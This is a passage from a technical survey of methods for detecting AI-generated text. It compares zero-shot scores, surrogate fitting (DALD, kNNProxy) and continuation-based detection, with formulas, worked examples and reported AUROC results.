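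By contrast, Chen and Khisti (2026) found in *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen Shannon Divergence* that most existing detectors improved with stronger scoring models, especially on stories by GPT-5-Chat, although some became worse. No rule based on the scoring model's size or age fits all these results. It is safer to try several scoring models on human and machine texts of the kind the detector will be used on.

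### The missing prompt

Even when the source model scores the text, the detector usually lacks the prompt, as in the capybara problem. Lacking the prompt can have much the same effect as scoring with a different model.

In *Glimpse*, the best of several introductions placed before the text raised GPT-4's AUROC on its own writing from 0.73 to 0.97. GPT-3.5 outperformed GPT-Neo on GPT-4's writing only with an introduction. Without one, it was level with GPT-Neo, which reached 0.906 on the same kinds of text. The introduction did not reveal the real prompt, and the detector used the same wording for human and machine text.

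Bao and colleagues compared the introductions on GPT-4 text from the same three collections they used in their main tests, so the main results may be somewhat better than a user would get on new material. Two of the introductions had the same wording and differed only in which speakers in the conversation said it, but they used one for GPT-4 and the other for the remaining models.

*The Impact of Prompts on Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Text* (Taguchi, Gu and Sakurai, 2024) tested the effect of giving the detector the real prompt. Llama 2 7B Chat summarised news articles, and GPT-2 XL scored the text for most detectors. Binoculars used a pair of Phi-1.5 models.

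| Detector | AUROC without the prompt | AUROC with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 0.474 | 0.998 |
| Entropy | 0.330 | 0.978 |
| DetectGPT | 0.453 | 1.000 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.819 | 0.958 |
| Binoculars | 0.877 | 0.999 |

The right-hand column probably overstates the benefit. Taguchi and colleagues added the prompt to the machine texts but not to the human texts. Because the prompt contained the whole article, it made the names and phrases in the summary much easier to predict. A human summary would also have become more predictable if the detector had been given the article first. A fair test would put the same article before both kinds of summary.

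The left-hand column doesn't have this problem. There, curvature and Binoculars, which correct for how predictable a passage is, handled a missing prompt much better than the simpler scores did. In Wang and colleagues' tests on newer source models, however, the average log-probability did better than either.

To find out why, Wang and colleagues compared text that OLMo 3.1 32B wrote by continuing the opening of a human text with text it wrote by following an instruction. Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC was 0.715 for the continuations and 0.515 for the instructed text. Leaving the standard deviation $\sigma$ out of the curvature formula barely changed either figure, so the cause had to be in the numerator, $\log p(x)-\mu$.

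In most of the collections, the instructed passages were about as probable as the plain continuations, but $\mu$, the detector's expected log-probability, changed. Suppose a machine-written continuation has an average log-probability of −2.0 per token and an expected value of −2.4, which puts it 0.4 above expectation. If an instruction leads the model to write in a more predictable style, the expected value might rise to −2.1 while the passage's average stays at −2.0, leaving it only 0.1 above expectation.

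With two models, $-\mu$ per token is the cross-entropy between them, which equals the entropy of the sampling model plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' distributions. For news from the CNN/DailyMail collection and Wikipedia articles from WikiText, this cross-entropy fell mainly because the two models agreed more closely. For answers to general questions, it fell mainly because the sampling model was more certain. Stories were an exception, in that the passages themselves became less probable. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the hidden prompts producing more varied stories.

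This account is incomplete, because Fast-DetectGPT still reached 0.825 on the same model's instructed text when Falcon 7B was the scoring model. The instruction makes detection harder, but how much harder depends on which model does the scoring.

### Comparing patterns with reference texts

DALD and kNNProxy address a mismatch by fitting an open scoring model to a closed model's writing. Three papers from 2026 instead keep an ordinary open model and change how the score is calculated.

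SurpMark, by Chen and Khisti, looks at the order in which predictable and surprising tokens occur. A token's surprisal is its negative log-probability. SurpMark sorts the surprisals into six or seven levels, from very predictable to very surprising, and counts how often each level follows each other one. The result is a table of transition rates, $M$. It compares the table for the passage with one from known machine texts and one from known human texts:

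$$S=\text{GJS}(M_{\text{machine}},M_{\text{passage}})-\text{GJS}(M_{\text{human}},M_{\text{passage}})$$

GJS, the generalised Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far two tables are from a weighted average of both. A low value of $S$ means the passage is closer to the machine texts.

The main signal is a pattern that Chen and Khisti call recovery. After a very surprising token, machine text tends to return at once to a predictable one. Suppose this happens 80% of the time in the machine references and 60% of the time in the human ones. A passage has 20 surprising tokens, and a predictable token follows 15 of them. The ratio of the two likelihoods is

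$$\Big(\frac{0.8}{0.6}\Big)^{15}\Big(\frac{0.2}{0.4}\Big)^{5}\approx2.3$$

so this pattern is 2.3 times as likely in machine text. With long references, SurpMark in effect does this calculation for every pair of levels.

This design tolerates a mismatch because the same scoring model processes the passage and both sets of references. If the model assigns slightly too low a probability to all modern text, that bias affects all three tables. SurpMark also uses only the log-probabilities of the passage's own tokens, so it could work with an interface that returned only input log-probabilities.

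When the small GPT-2 Large scored text from GPT-5-Chat, SurpMark reached an AUROC of 0.813 with seven levels and 0.783 with six. Fast-DetectGPT reached 0.434 and Binoculars 0.497. However, SurpMark had an important advantage because its 300 machine-written reference texts came from GPT-5-Chat and from the same collection as the test passages. R-Detect, an earlier detector that also uses reference texts, is a fairer comparison and reached 0.678.

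The references don't need to be on the same subject as the text being tested. In a test with older commercial and open source models, SurpMark's AUROC on restaurant and business reviews was 0.902 with other reviews as references, 0.883 with stories and 0.855 with scientific abstracts. The test is weaker evidence of how SurpMark would do on text from a model missing from its references. Even with reviews as references, it caught only 63% of the machine-written reviews at a 5% false positive rate.

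More levels would describe the pattern in finer detail, but each transition rate would be estimated from fewer examples. Chen and Khisti calculate that the best number of levels grows with the fifth root of the amount of reference text, so doubling the number of levels would take 32 times as much text. In practice, accuracy improved little beyond 100 reference texts.

### Using only the least likely tokens

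Guo and colleagues observe that much of any passage consists of stock phrases that people and models use alike. Any scoring model gives these phrases high probability, so including them in the average makes human and machine text harder to tell apart. Their detector, Uncertainty, keeps only the 15% of tokens with the lowest probabilities, or 30 tokens in a 200-token passage. In one comparison, the gap in average log-rank between human and machine text was 1.59 for low-probability tokens and 0.45 for high-probability ones.

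The score combines the average log-probability of the selected tokens with the average Rényi entropy at the same positions:

$$H_\alpha=\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log\sum_v p(v)^\alpha$$

This approaches ordinary entropy as $\alpha$ approaches 1. Lower values of $\alpha$ give more weight to unlikely tokens, and higher values give more weight to the most likely ones. Uncertainty includes entropy because it depends on the probability of every possible token at a position, so it changes little if the writer swaps one unlikely word for another. The method therefore needs the full distribution. A second version, Uncertainty++, also samples alternative tokens at each position, as Fast-DetectGPT's general form does, and measures how far the passage's least likely tokens lie above the least likely tokens in those samples.

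With GPT-J as the scoring model, Uncertainty++ reached an AUROC of 0.941 on scientific texts by GPT-5, against 0.817 for Fast-DetectGPT. For Gemini 3 Flash, its lead was much smaller, at 0.928 to 0.914. Subject matter also had a large effect, as Uncertainty++ reached only 0.774 on GPT-5's answers about finance, slightly below the simpler Uncertainty.

Most of the benefit came from selecting tokens, and the entropy term added little. When Guo and colleagues removed the selection in a test on Reddit posts, the average AUROC for 12 source models fell from 0.956 to 0.889. Removing the entropy term lowered it only to 0.947. But for GPT-4 Turbo, the only closed model in that test, removing the selection raised the AUROC from 0.889 to 0.953. The least likely tokens are therefore not always the most informative, and the GPT-5 results may not carry over to other commercial models.

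### Measuring how sharply entropy changes

Wang and colleagues propose a score, RelPPR, that uses only the entropy at each position. The tokens the writer chose affect the score only as context for later ones. They hypothesize that people spread information fairly evenly, while models alternate between long predictable stretches and a few points where many continuations are plausible.

RelPPR measures the prominence of each peak in the entropy. It searches in each direction from the peak until it reaches a higher point or an end of the passage, and finds the lowest entropy on each side. The prominence is the peak's height above the higher of these two low points. The score is the sum of the prominences divided by the passage's length and by the average entropy.

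If five positions have entropies of 1.0, 3.0, 0.5, 2.0 and 1.0, the peaks at 3.0 and 2.0 have prominences of 2.0 and 1.0. These add up to 3.0, or 0.6 per position. Dividing by the average entropy of 1.5 gives a score of 0.4. A smoother passage with entropies of 1.5, 1.8, 1.3, 1.6 and 1.3 has the same average entropy, but its two peaks each have a prominence of only 0.3. Its score is 0.08, so the first passage looks more like machine text.

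With Qwen3.5 2B as the scoring model, RelPPR had an average AUROC of 0.871 for the five assistants. Plain entropy, the best existing score, averaged 0.812 when low entropy was taken as the sign of machine text. The peaks alone, without division by the average entropy, reached only 0.597. Much of RelPPR's accuracy therefore comes from the lower average entropy of machine text, and the fluctuations add a smaller improvement. On medical answers of about 30 words, RelPPR reached only 0.563. The source models were all open-weight, so its accuracy on closed models is unknown.

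The next table brings together the results of all three new scores for source models from 2025 and 2026.

| Source model | Scoring model | Average log-probability | Fast-DetectGPT | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | GPT-2 Large | 0.496 | 0.434 | 0.813 (SurpMark) |
| GPT-5 | GPT-J | 0.730 | 0.817 | 0.941 (Uncertainty++) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-J | 0.781 | 0.914 | 0.928 (Uncertainty++) |
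| GLM-4.5-Flash | GPT-J | 0.747 | 0.920 | 0.975 (Uncertainty++) |
| Five open-weight assistants | Qwen3.5 2B | 0.772 | 0.588 | 0.871 (RelPPR) |

We can't use these figures to rank the new scores, because the texts and scoring models differ. Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC alone ranges from 0.434 to 0.920. Each new score beat Fast-DetectGPT in its own tests, but the size of the lead depends partly on whether the scoring model suited Fast-DetectGPT.

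When the scoring model did not write the text, RelPPR's performance relative to Fast-DetectGPT can depend on which scoring model is used. On text from OLMo 3.1 32B, RelPPR had an AUROC of 0.887 with Qwen3.5 2B, and Fast-DetectGPT had 0.515. With Falcon 7B, RelPPR had 0.602 and Fast-DetectGPT had 0.825. RelPPR's lead is 0.372 when both detectors use Qwen3.5 2B, but only 0.062 when each uses the scoring model that suits it best.

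## Fitting an open model to a closed model's writing

A company that withholds its model's probabilities still releases the model's writing, and each token of that writing is sampled from those probabilities. If a model gives "Joe" a probability of 0.37 after "President", it will write "Joe" in about 370 of every 1,000 replies that reach the same point. With enough replies, an outsider could estimate the probabilities by counting how often each token appears.

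A context of more than a few words almost never occurs twice, so a method has to combine evidence from similar contexts. DALD does this by fine-tuning a surrogate model on the closed model's text. kNNProxy stores the text and looks up similar contexts when it checks a passage. Both then run an ordinary detector, such as Fast-DetectGPT or Binoculars, on the adjusted probabilities.

### Fine-tuning on collected replies

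In *DALD*, Zeng, Tang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 5,000 prompts and replies. For ChatGPT and GPT-4, they took the replies from WildChat, a public collection of conversations, and used the dates to match the exact model version. For Claude 3 Opus, they collected the replies themselves by sending it WildChat prompts.

The training raises the probability of the closed model's replies:

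$$\max_\theta\sum_{(P,X)}\sum_j\log p_\theta(x_j\mid P,x_{<j})$$

Here $P$ is a prompt, $X$ is the reply and $\theta$ is the adjustable weights. Only the reply's tokens count towards the total, so the surrogate doesn't learn to imitate the people who wrote the prompts. In expectation, the total is best when the surrogate's probabilities match the closed model's, so training can use samples in place of those probabilities. Zeng and colleagues used a technique called LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. Training took under ten minutes on four graphics processors.

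They then used the fitted model in Fast-DetectGPT. The table gives AUROCs, and its last two columns compare a surrogate fitted to the model that wrote the test passages with one fitted only to GPT-4.

| Test passages | GPT-Neo and GPT-J, unfitted | Llama 2, unfitted | Llama 2, fitted to the source | Llama 2, fitted to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, medical answers | 0.931 | 0.905 | 0.985 | 0.983 |
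| GPT-4, medical answers | 0.818 | 0.800 | 0.979 | 0.979 |
| GPT-4, news | 0.914 | 0.707 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| GPT-4, stories | 0.952 | 0.930 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Claude 3 Opus, medical answers | 0.890 | 0.888 | 0.994 | 0.988 |
| Claude 3 Opus, news | 0.983 | 0.914 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Claude 3 Opus, stories | 0.945 | 0.925 | 0.999 | 0.998 |

The gain depended heavily on the surrogate. On Claude's medical answers, fitting raised the AUROC from 0.78 to 0.91 with Llama 3 8B, but only from 0.89 to 0.90 with GPT-Neo. The Claude results are less certain than they look, because the paper gives three different AUROCs (0.942, 0.963 and 0.994) for the medical answers with a fitted Llama 2.

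An outside test found much smaller gains. Wong and colleagues ran the published version of the fitted Llama 2 on the GPT-4 passages from the Glimpse tests and got an AUROC of 0.899, about the same as the 0.900 for the unfitted GPT-Neo pair. In Zeng and colleagues' own three GPT-4 tests, the fitted model averaged 0.991. Both sets of passages used 30-token openings from the same three collections of human writing, so the subject matter doesn't explain the gap. The instructions given to GPT-4 may have differed.

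### Why an approximate match might be enough

Five thousand replies can't reveal a closed model's probabilities exactly. Zeng and colleagues argue that they don't have to. Suppose that, under the source model's own probabilities, the curvature of machine passages is at least $\Delta$ higher than that of human passages. If the fitted model's curvature for each passage is within $\Delta/3$ of the source model's, the two errors can close at most two-thirds of the gap:

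$$\Delta-\frac{\Delta}{3}-\frac{\Delta}{3}=\frac{\Delta}{3}$$

With human text at 0 and machine text at 3, for example, the fitted model could give 1 and 2 and still separate them.

They prove that enough training samples will bring the fitted model this close. The proof assumes that fine-tuning gets within a small $\varepsilon$ of the best possible loss. This difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the source's distribution and the surrogate's, so by Pinsker's inequality the surrogate assigns a total probability of at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$ to the wrong tokens. If this is small, the passage's log-probability and its expected value can't change much either.

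Two steps in the proof are doubtful. The first assumes that the surrogate is accurate on human passages as well as machine ones, although it trains only on machine replies. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge "taking quite a liberty" with this assumption. The second divides the error at each position by the smallest probability of any token in the passage, and assumes that this probability is reasonably large. If the surrogate misplaces 1% of the probability and the passage contains a token with a probability of one in 100,000, the limit on the error in log-probability is 1,000 per token, which is too large to be useful. The theorem describes conditions under which a rough match would work, but doesn't show that DALD meets them.

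If the open model matched the closed model perfectly, text sampled from the closed model's full distribution would have an expected curvature of zero, not a high one, so detection would depend on human text scoring well below zero. A detector needs a gap between the scores of human and machine text, and matching the source model closely is only one way to get it.

Sun, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Mismatch Risk*, put more weight on closeness. They had nine open models continue news articles and used each one to score all nine sets. Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC averaged 0.94 when the scoring model had written the text and 0.71 when it hadn't. They also prove a limit on how far a detection score $T$, with values between $-B$ and $B$, can change:

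$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}[T]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{surrogate}}[T]\big|\le B\sqrt{2D}$$

$D$ is the divergence between the two models. The inequality compares the average score of text written by the source with that of text written by the surrogate, and does not cover human text. A large divergence can come with a large difference in scores, but does not have to. In one exception in the paper's results, entropy detected text better when the scoring model was not the source, with an AUROC of 0.71, against 0.55 when it was.

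Sun and colleagues trained a program, DetectRouter, to choose one of ten open models for each passage rather than fit a surrogate. When Fast-DetectGPT used the chosen model instead of a fixed Llama 3 8B, its average AUROC on a benchmark of seven model families rose from 0.810 to 0.909, and its AUROC on GPT-4o's text rose from 0.749 to 0.943. An unmodified open model can therefore do well on closed models' text if the right one is chosen for each passage, though DetectRouter needed examples of closed models' writing to learn how to choose.

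### Looking up what the closed model wrote

kNNProxy, from April 2026, leaves the surrogate's weights alone. Wong and colleagues adapted it from an earlier technique for improving text generation, in which a language model consults a store of examples before it predicts each token.

To build the store, they run the closed model's replies through the surrogate. At each position, they save the surrogate's internal vector for the preceding text, $h_n$, and the token that came next, $y_n$. The largest store had six million pairs. If each vector had 4,000 numbers of two bytes, the vectors in that store would take up about 48 gigabytes uncompressed.

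When a passage arrives, the surrogate computes a vector $q_i$ for the context at each position $i$. The method finds the $k$ stored vectors closest to it and weights them by distance:

$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(-\text{dist}(q_i,h_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{l}\exp(-\text{dist}(q_i,h_l)/\tau)}$$

The sum runs over the $k$ neighbours. A small $\tau$ gives nearly all the weight to the closest ones. Each neighbour then votes for the token that followed it, so the retrieved probability of a token $v$ is the total weight of the neighbours with $y_j=v$:

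$$p_{\text{store}}(v)=\sum_{j:\,y_j=v}\alpha_{ij}$$

The final distribution mixes this with the surrogate's own:

$$\hat p(v)=\lambda\,p_{\text{surrogate}}(v)+(1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{store}}(v)$$

At the position after "President" in the earlier example, the method might find four neighbours at distances 2, 4, 4 and 6, whose next words are "Biden", "Joe", "Biden" and "Obama" respectively. With $\tau=2$, their weights would be 0.53, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.07. The table uses $\lambda=0.5$ and an assumed surrogate probability of 0.01 for "Obama".

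| Token | Surrogate | Store | Mixture | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.28 | −0.27 |
| Biden | 0.24 | 0.73 | 0.49 | +0.70 |
| Donald | 0.11 | 0 | 0.055 | −0.69 |
| Obama | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.041 | +1.41 |

Any token that none of the neighbours supports loses the same amount, $\log\lambda$, whatever probability the surrogate assigned it. A passage therefore gains probability where its words match what the closed model wrote in similar contexts and loses it elsewhere.

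### The error bound and the adaptive settings

Wong and colleagues derive a limit on the total difference between the closed model's probabilities and the retrieved ones. With a chance of at least $1-\delta$, it is no more than

$$L\,r_{\text{eff}}+V\sqrt{\frac{\log(2V/\delta)}{2k_{\text{eff}}}}$$

The first term accounts for neighbours that are too far away. $r_{\text{eff}}$ is their weighted average distance, 3.1 in the example, and $L$ measures how quickly the closed model's probabilities change from one context to another. The second term accounts for the randomness of a small sample. $V$ is the size of the vocabulary, and $k_{\text{eff}}=1/\sum_j\alpha_{ij}^2$ is the effective number of neighbours, 2.7 in the example because the closest one has over half the weight.

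The formula gives no useful guarantee. The total difference between two probability distributions can never exceed 2, but the formula's second term alone is about 4,200 for a vocabulary of 50,000, a 95% chance and 1,024 equally weighted neighbours, the largest number tested. Getting that term below 2 would take over four billion neighbours, and the store has six million entries.

The formula is still a reasonable guide to a trade-off in which more neighbours reduce the randomness but bring in less relevant contexts. At each position, kNNProxy chooses the $k$ and $\tau$ that minimise $c\,r_{\text{eff}}+1/\sqrt{k_{\text{eff}}}$, where $c$ is a constant. It then sets $\lambda$ by comparing this minimum with the passage's median. A typical position gets $\lambda=0.5$, and one with unusually close and plentiful neighbours relies more on the store.

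These adaptive settings added little. With a fixed $\lambda$, the AUROC rose steadily from 0.810 with no retrieval ($\lambda=1$) to 0.905 when the store had 90% of the weight, and the adaptive version reached 0.911. Finally, the method clips very low log-probabilities, replacing each $\ell_i$ with $\max(\ell_i,-7.5)$. Clipping contributed about a third as much as retrieval. It doesn't depend on the store, so any of the other detectors could use it.

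### What the 0.990 compares

Wong and colleagues tested kNNProxy on eight commercial models, using 900 human passages and 3,600 machine ones. The passages are news articles (XSum), stories (WritingPrompts), answers to medical questions (PubMedQA) and scientific abstracts (arXiv). For all eight models, the store held GPT-4 replies from WildChat. In the main results, kNNProxy averaged 0.990, Glimpse 0.930, DALD 0.923 and Fast-DetectGPT 0.893.

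These figures come from two detectors, which the full results report separately. The 0.990 comes from Binoculars with kNNProxy, and the other three come from Fast-DetectGPT's curvature score.

| Source model | Curvature, unfitted | Curvature, DALD | Curvature, Glimpse | Curvature, kNNProxy | Binoculars, unfitted | Binoculars, kNNProxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.949 | 0.977 | 0.976 | 0.976 | 0.994 | 0.996 |
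| GPT-4 | 0.900 | 0.899 | 0.913 | 0.958 | 0.981 | 0.994 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.854 | 0.811 | 0.845 | 0.948 | 0.966 | 0.989 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.926 | 0.966 | 0.961 | 0.961 | 0.981 | 0.992 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.947 | 0.965 | 0.974 | 0.967 | 0.986 | 0.991 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.810 | 0.899 | 0.924 | 0.946 | 0.971 | 0.988 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.807 | 0.889 | 0.860 | 0.890 | 0.920 | 0.975 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.955 | 0.981 | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.990 | 0.993 |
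| Average | 0.893 | 0.923 | 0.930 | 0.954 | 0.974 | 0.990 |

When both use the same score, kNNProxy leads Glimpse by 0.024 rather than 0.060. Unfitted Binoculars beat every version of curvature, so the choice of detector mattered more than the fitting. That ranking may not hold for current models, since Binoculars was barely better than guessing when Qwen3.5 2B scored text from the newer open assistants. The surrogates also differ within the curvature columns, where the unfitted detector used GPT-Neo and GPT-J, DALD used Llama 2, and kNNProxy used the two Falcon models.

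kNNProxy performs about as well as Glimpse does with its intended scoring model, GPT-4, and has the practical advantage of still working when that model is no longer available. The Glimpse baseline had to use davinci-002 for scoring instead, but results with GPT-4 are still available for five of the source models. They average between 0.956 and 0.958, depending on how Glimpse estimated the tail, while curvature with kNNProxy averages 0.950 on the same five. In a separate test, adding an introduction before the passage, as Glimpse also does, raised kNNProxy's score from 0.953 to as much as 0.961.

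Neither the kNNProxy paper nor the DALD paper reports usable figures for false positives. Wong and colleagues report only AUROC for kNNProxy and, on another benchmark, an F1 score. Zeng and colleagues plot curves showing that DALD catches more machine text than its rivals at low false positive rates, but give no numbers.

### The samples a detector now needs

kNNProxy falls between zero-shot detectors and trained classifiers. Wong and colleagues call it training-free because it never changes the surrogate's weights, but its store consists of examples labelled as machine text, which someone must collect before the detector can work.

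On DetectRL, a benchmark that includes paraphrased and altered machine text, kNNProxy raised Curvature's average AUROC across four subjects from 0.580 to 0.992 and that of Binoculars from 0.870 to 0.999. In this test, kNNProxy's store came from the benchmark's own training data, which had the same subjects, source models and kinds of alteration as the test data. The unfitted detectors didn't use that data, so a classifier trained on it would have been a fairer comparison.

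Wong and colleagues tested unfamiliar models by building a store from one of DetectRL's four source models and trying it on the other three. They report F1, which combines the share of machine texts caught with the share of flagged texts that are machine-written, and is 1 for a perfect detector. Binoculars averaged 0.906 with kNNProxy and 0.737 without it. On unfamiliar subjects, it averaged 0.909 with kNNProxy and 0.774 without it.

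Part of this gain may come from the choice of threshold. kNNProxy used one threshold for everything, and the paper doesn't explain how it was chosen. The unfitted detectors have no store, but their scores still vary with the training set, so their thresholds apparently came from that set. With a threshold from Claude's text, unfitted curvature had an F1 of 0.012 or less on the other three models. Claude Instant also remained hard to detect. With stores from other models, Binoculars had an F1 between 0.68 and 0.76 on its text, compared with at least 0.95 on text from the others.

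For passages on mixed subjects, Wong and colleagues keep a separate store for each subject. A sentence-embedding model turns the passage into a vector, finds the nearest example sentences and picks the subject that most of them belong to:

$$\hat m=\arg\max_m\frac{\text{neighbours from subject }m}{\text{all neighbours}}$$

The router found the right subject over 97% of the time when that subject had a store. For subjects without a store, routing to the most similar subject gave an average F1 of 0.911, hardly better than the 0.909 for a single store from another subject. For each of the four subjects, at least one of the single stores did better than the router's choice.

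DALD's tests on unfamiliar material are more encouraging. The surrogate fitted to one version of GPT-4 had an AUROC of at least 0.978 on several later versions and at least 0.985 on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. On programming solutions, it reached 0.908, compared with 0.684 for unfitted Fast-DetectGPT. The AUROC of 0.996 on German isn't evidence of transfer, because Zeng and colleagues fitted the surrogate to an additional 1,000 replies, all in German. Their results on GPT-4 shrank so much in the outside test that the figures for later versions also need an independent check.

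Neither method needs much text. DALD needed 500 to 1,000 samples to match the unfitted GPT-Neo pair, and performed best with about 2,000 or more. kNNProxy's AUROC rose from 0.879 with 10,000 stored tokens, perhaps twenty or thirty replies, to 0.943 with six million. Collecting samples is easy while the model is on sale, but knowing which model to sample, and with what instructions, is harder.

### Probabilities or style

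Several results suggest that fitting works by learning a style that many assistants share. If so, one fitted surrogate could serve for most of them. If fitting instead recovers the source model's probabilities, a detector needs samples from every model whose text it might have to detect.

DALD detected Claude's text almost as well after training on GPT-4's text as after training on Claude's. Zeng and colleagues conclude that closed models have similar distributions. In one kNNProxy comparison, a store of GPT-4 text worked best for all five source models. On text from Claude 3 Sonnet, the GPT-4 store gave an AUROC of 0.966 and a store of Claude text gave 0.916. The text in the Claude store probably came from the older Claude Instant, and the stores may have differed in size and subject, so the gap may not be due only to the choice of model.

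Wong and colleagues also give one example comparing GPT-4's answer to a medical question with a human's. Before retrieval, the average log-probabilities were −2.71 for GPT-4 and −2.66 for the human, so the human answer looked slightly more like machine text. After retrieval, they were −2.99 and −3.35. The detector could now tell the answers apart, but GPT-4's answer had become less probable. If retrieval were bringing the surrogate closer to GPT-4's probabilities, the surrogate should on average assign higher probability to GPT-4's text. One example proves little, but the same measurement over all the test passages would be informative and easy to make.

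However, the stores do keep something specific to each model. Wong and colleagues built one for each of DetectRL's four source models and attributed each passage to the model whose store made it most probable. They were right 84% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. What the stores keep could still be style, since models differ in their favourite words, but the result rules out the idea that fitting learns only what all assistants have in common.

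Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Imitate Before Detect*, separated imitation from style more directly. They wanted to detect human text that a model had polished, and compared two ways of training GPT-Neo. The first was ordinary fine-tuning on machine text, as in DALD. The second used 500 pairs of passages, each a human original $x_h$ and GPT-3.5's polished version $x_m$, and trained the model to prefer the polished one:

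$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\left[\log s\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x_m)}{p_0(x_m)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x_h)}{p_0(x_h)}\right)\right]$$

Here $p_0$ is the model before training, $s$ is the logistic function (which turns any number into a probability), and $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from $p_0$. On text polished by GPT-3.5, the unfitted model had an AUROC of 0.79. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered it to 0.65, and training on pairs raised it to 0.95. On text polished by GPT-4o, which was not in the training data, the AUROC was 0.69 for the unfitted model, 0.67 with ordinary fine-tuning and 0.89 with training on pairs.

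The two texts in each pair share their content, so training on them mainly teaches the open model how GPT-3.5 rewrites. If GPT-3.5 changes "explore" to "delve", ordinary fine-tuning makes "delve" more likely, along with all the human content around it. Training on pairs also makes "explore" less likely relative to "delve". This explains why imitation can fail on polished text, but it doesn't show what happens with text a model wrote from scratch, where DALD had its successes.

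Fu, Guo and Li (2025), in *DetectAnyLLM*, gave up imitation altogether. They used the same training pairs and the same GPT-Neo, but trained it to produce a curvature $c$ near 0 for human text and near 100 for machine text:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[\,|c(x_h)|+|100-c(x_m)|\,\big]$$

Ordinary machine text has a curvature of about 3, so a model trained this way no longer has to resemble any real source. It still had the highest AUROC on new text from 17 models, 13 of them closed, scoring 0.953 compared with 0.860 for the method of Chen and colleagues and 0.777 for Fast-DetectGPT. At a 5% false positive rate, it caught 78% of the machine text, while the method of Chen and colleagues caught 41% and Fast-DetectGPT caught 43%.

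A detector can therefore work well without the source's probabilities if it also has human examples to learn from. *Beyond Global Scalars* (2026) makes the same argument for its own trained detector, which uses Qwen2 0.5B to score text from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and three other models. The detector's AUROC was only 0.03 to 0.07 lower on closed models than on open ones. In the same tests, DetectAnyLLM averaged 0.771, well below its original results, so a style learned from GPT-3.5 in 2024 doesn't fully carry over to 2026 models.

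In *Human Texts Are Outliers*, Zeng, Tang and colleagues (2025) suggest why one style might cover many models. They used an encoder to turn texts into vectors and found that machine texts were closer to each other (average distance 0.30) than human texts were (0.47). However, they had trained the encoder to place related texts close together, which may have produced some of the clustering.

An experiment using an open model as the source could show whether fitting recovers the source's probabilities or teaches the surrogate a style. Researchers would fit the surrogate to the source's text without using its probabilities, then compare the two models' distributions on new machine and human passages. If fitting recovers probabilities, the divergence between them should fall, and fall further for that source than for other models. If detection improves while the divergence stays the same or grows,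 the surrogate has learned a style. Zeng and colleagues came close to this experiment when they fitted GPT-2 to Llama 3 and found that GPT-2's curvature scores moved towards Llama 3's. But very different distributions can produce the same curvature, so they would have needed to compare the probabilities directly. An outsider could make a similar comparison for a closed model that returns output log-probabilities, using the model's own replies.

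## Detection from generated text alone

GPT-6 Astra returns no log-probabilities, and in 2025 neither did the models from Anthropic and Mistral. A detector can still learn about such a model from the text the model writes. It can have the model continue a passage from the middle and check whether it produces the same ending, or ask for the next word many times and count how often each word appears. It can also have a model rewrite the whole passage and measure how much changes.

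### Continuing the passage from the middle

A language model given the same opening several times tends to write very similar continuations, while human endings vary more. Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *DNA-GPT*, built a detector on this difference. It cuts a passage in two, has the suspected model continue the first part $K$ times, and compares the continuations with the original ending. The comparison uses n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive words:

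$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{n=4}^{25}n\log n\;\frac{|G_n(Y_k)\cap G_n(Y_0)|}{|Y_k|\,|G_n(Y_0)|}$$

Here $Y_0$ is the original ending, $Y_k$ is a continuation of length $|Y_k|$, and $G_n(Y)$ is the set of n-grams in $Y$. The factor $n\log n$ gives longer matches more weight, from 5.5 for four words to 80 for 25 words.

Suppose the original ending is "it is important to consider the scale of the analysis". The model's first continuation is "so it is important to consider the patient's own neighbourhood", and its second is "each study should state the scale of the area covered". All three have ten words. The first continuation shares a run of six words with the original, which contains three 4-grams, two 5-grams and one 6-gram. The original has seven, six and five n-grams of those lengths, so the first continuation scores

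$$5.55\times\frac{3}{10\times7}+8.05\times\frac{2}{10\times6}+10.75\times\frac{1}{10\times5}=0.72$$

The second continuation shares only "the scale of the" with the original and scores 0.08. The passage's score is the average of the two, 0.40. If the original had ended with "a county average can hide one very bad street", neither continuation would share four words in a row with it, and the score would be zero.

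A teacher can interpret shared n-grams as evidence more easily than a curvature of 3. In one example in the paper, several of GPT-3.5's continuations of a medical answer repeated the same 18 words from the original. A short match such as "it is important to consider" is much weaker evidence, because people use the phrase too. Yang and colleagues warn that even substantial overlap can lead to a wrong verdict.

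They also define a second score, for models that return log-probabilities. With $X$ for the first part of the passage, it is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\frac{p(Y_0\mid X)}{p(Y_k\mid X)}$$

This method resembles DetectGPT but uses new continuations instead of slightly altered copies. It needs input log-probabilities for the original ending, so it does not work with an interface that returns only text.

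The number of continuations a detector needs depends on how much more probable machine endings are than human ones. If the average gap in log-probability is $\Delta$, this number grows with $1/\Delta^2$, so halving the gap quadruples the number.

### Knowing the source model and its settings

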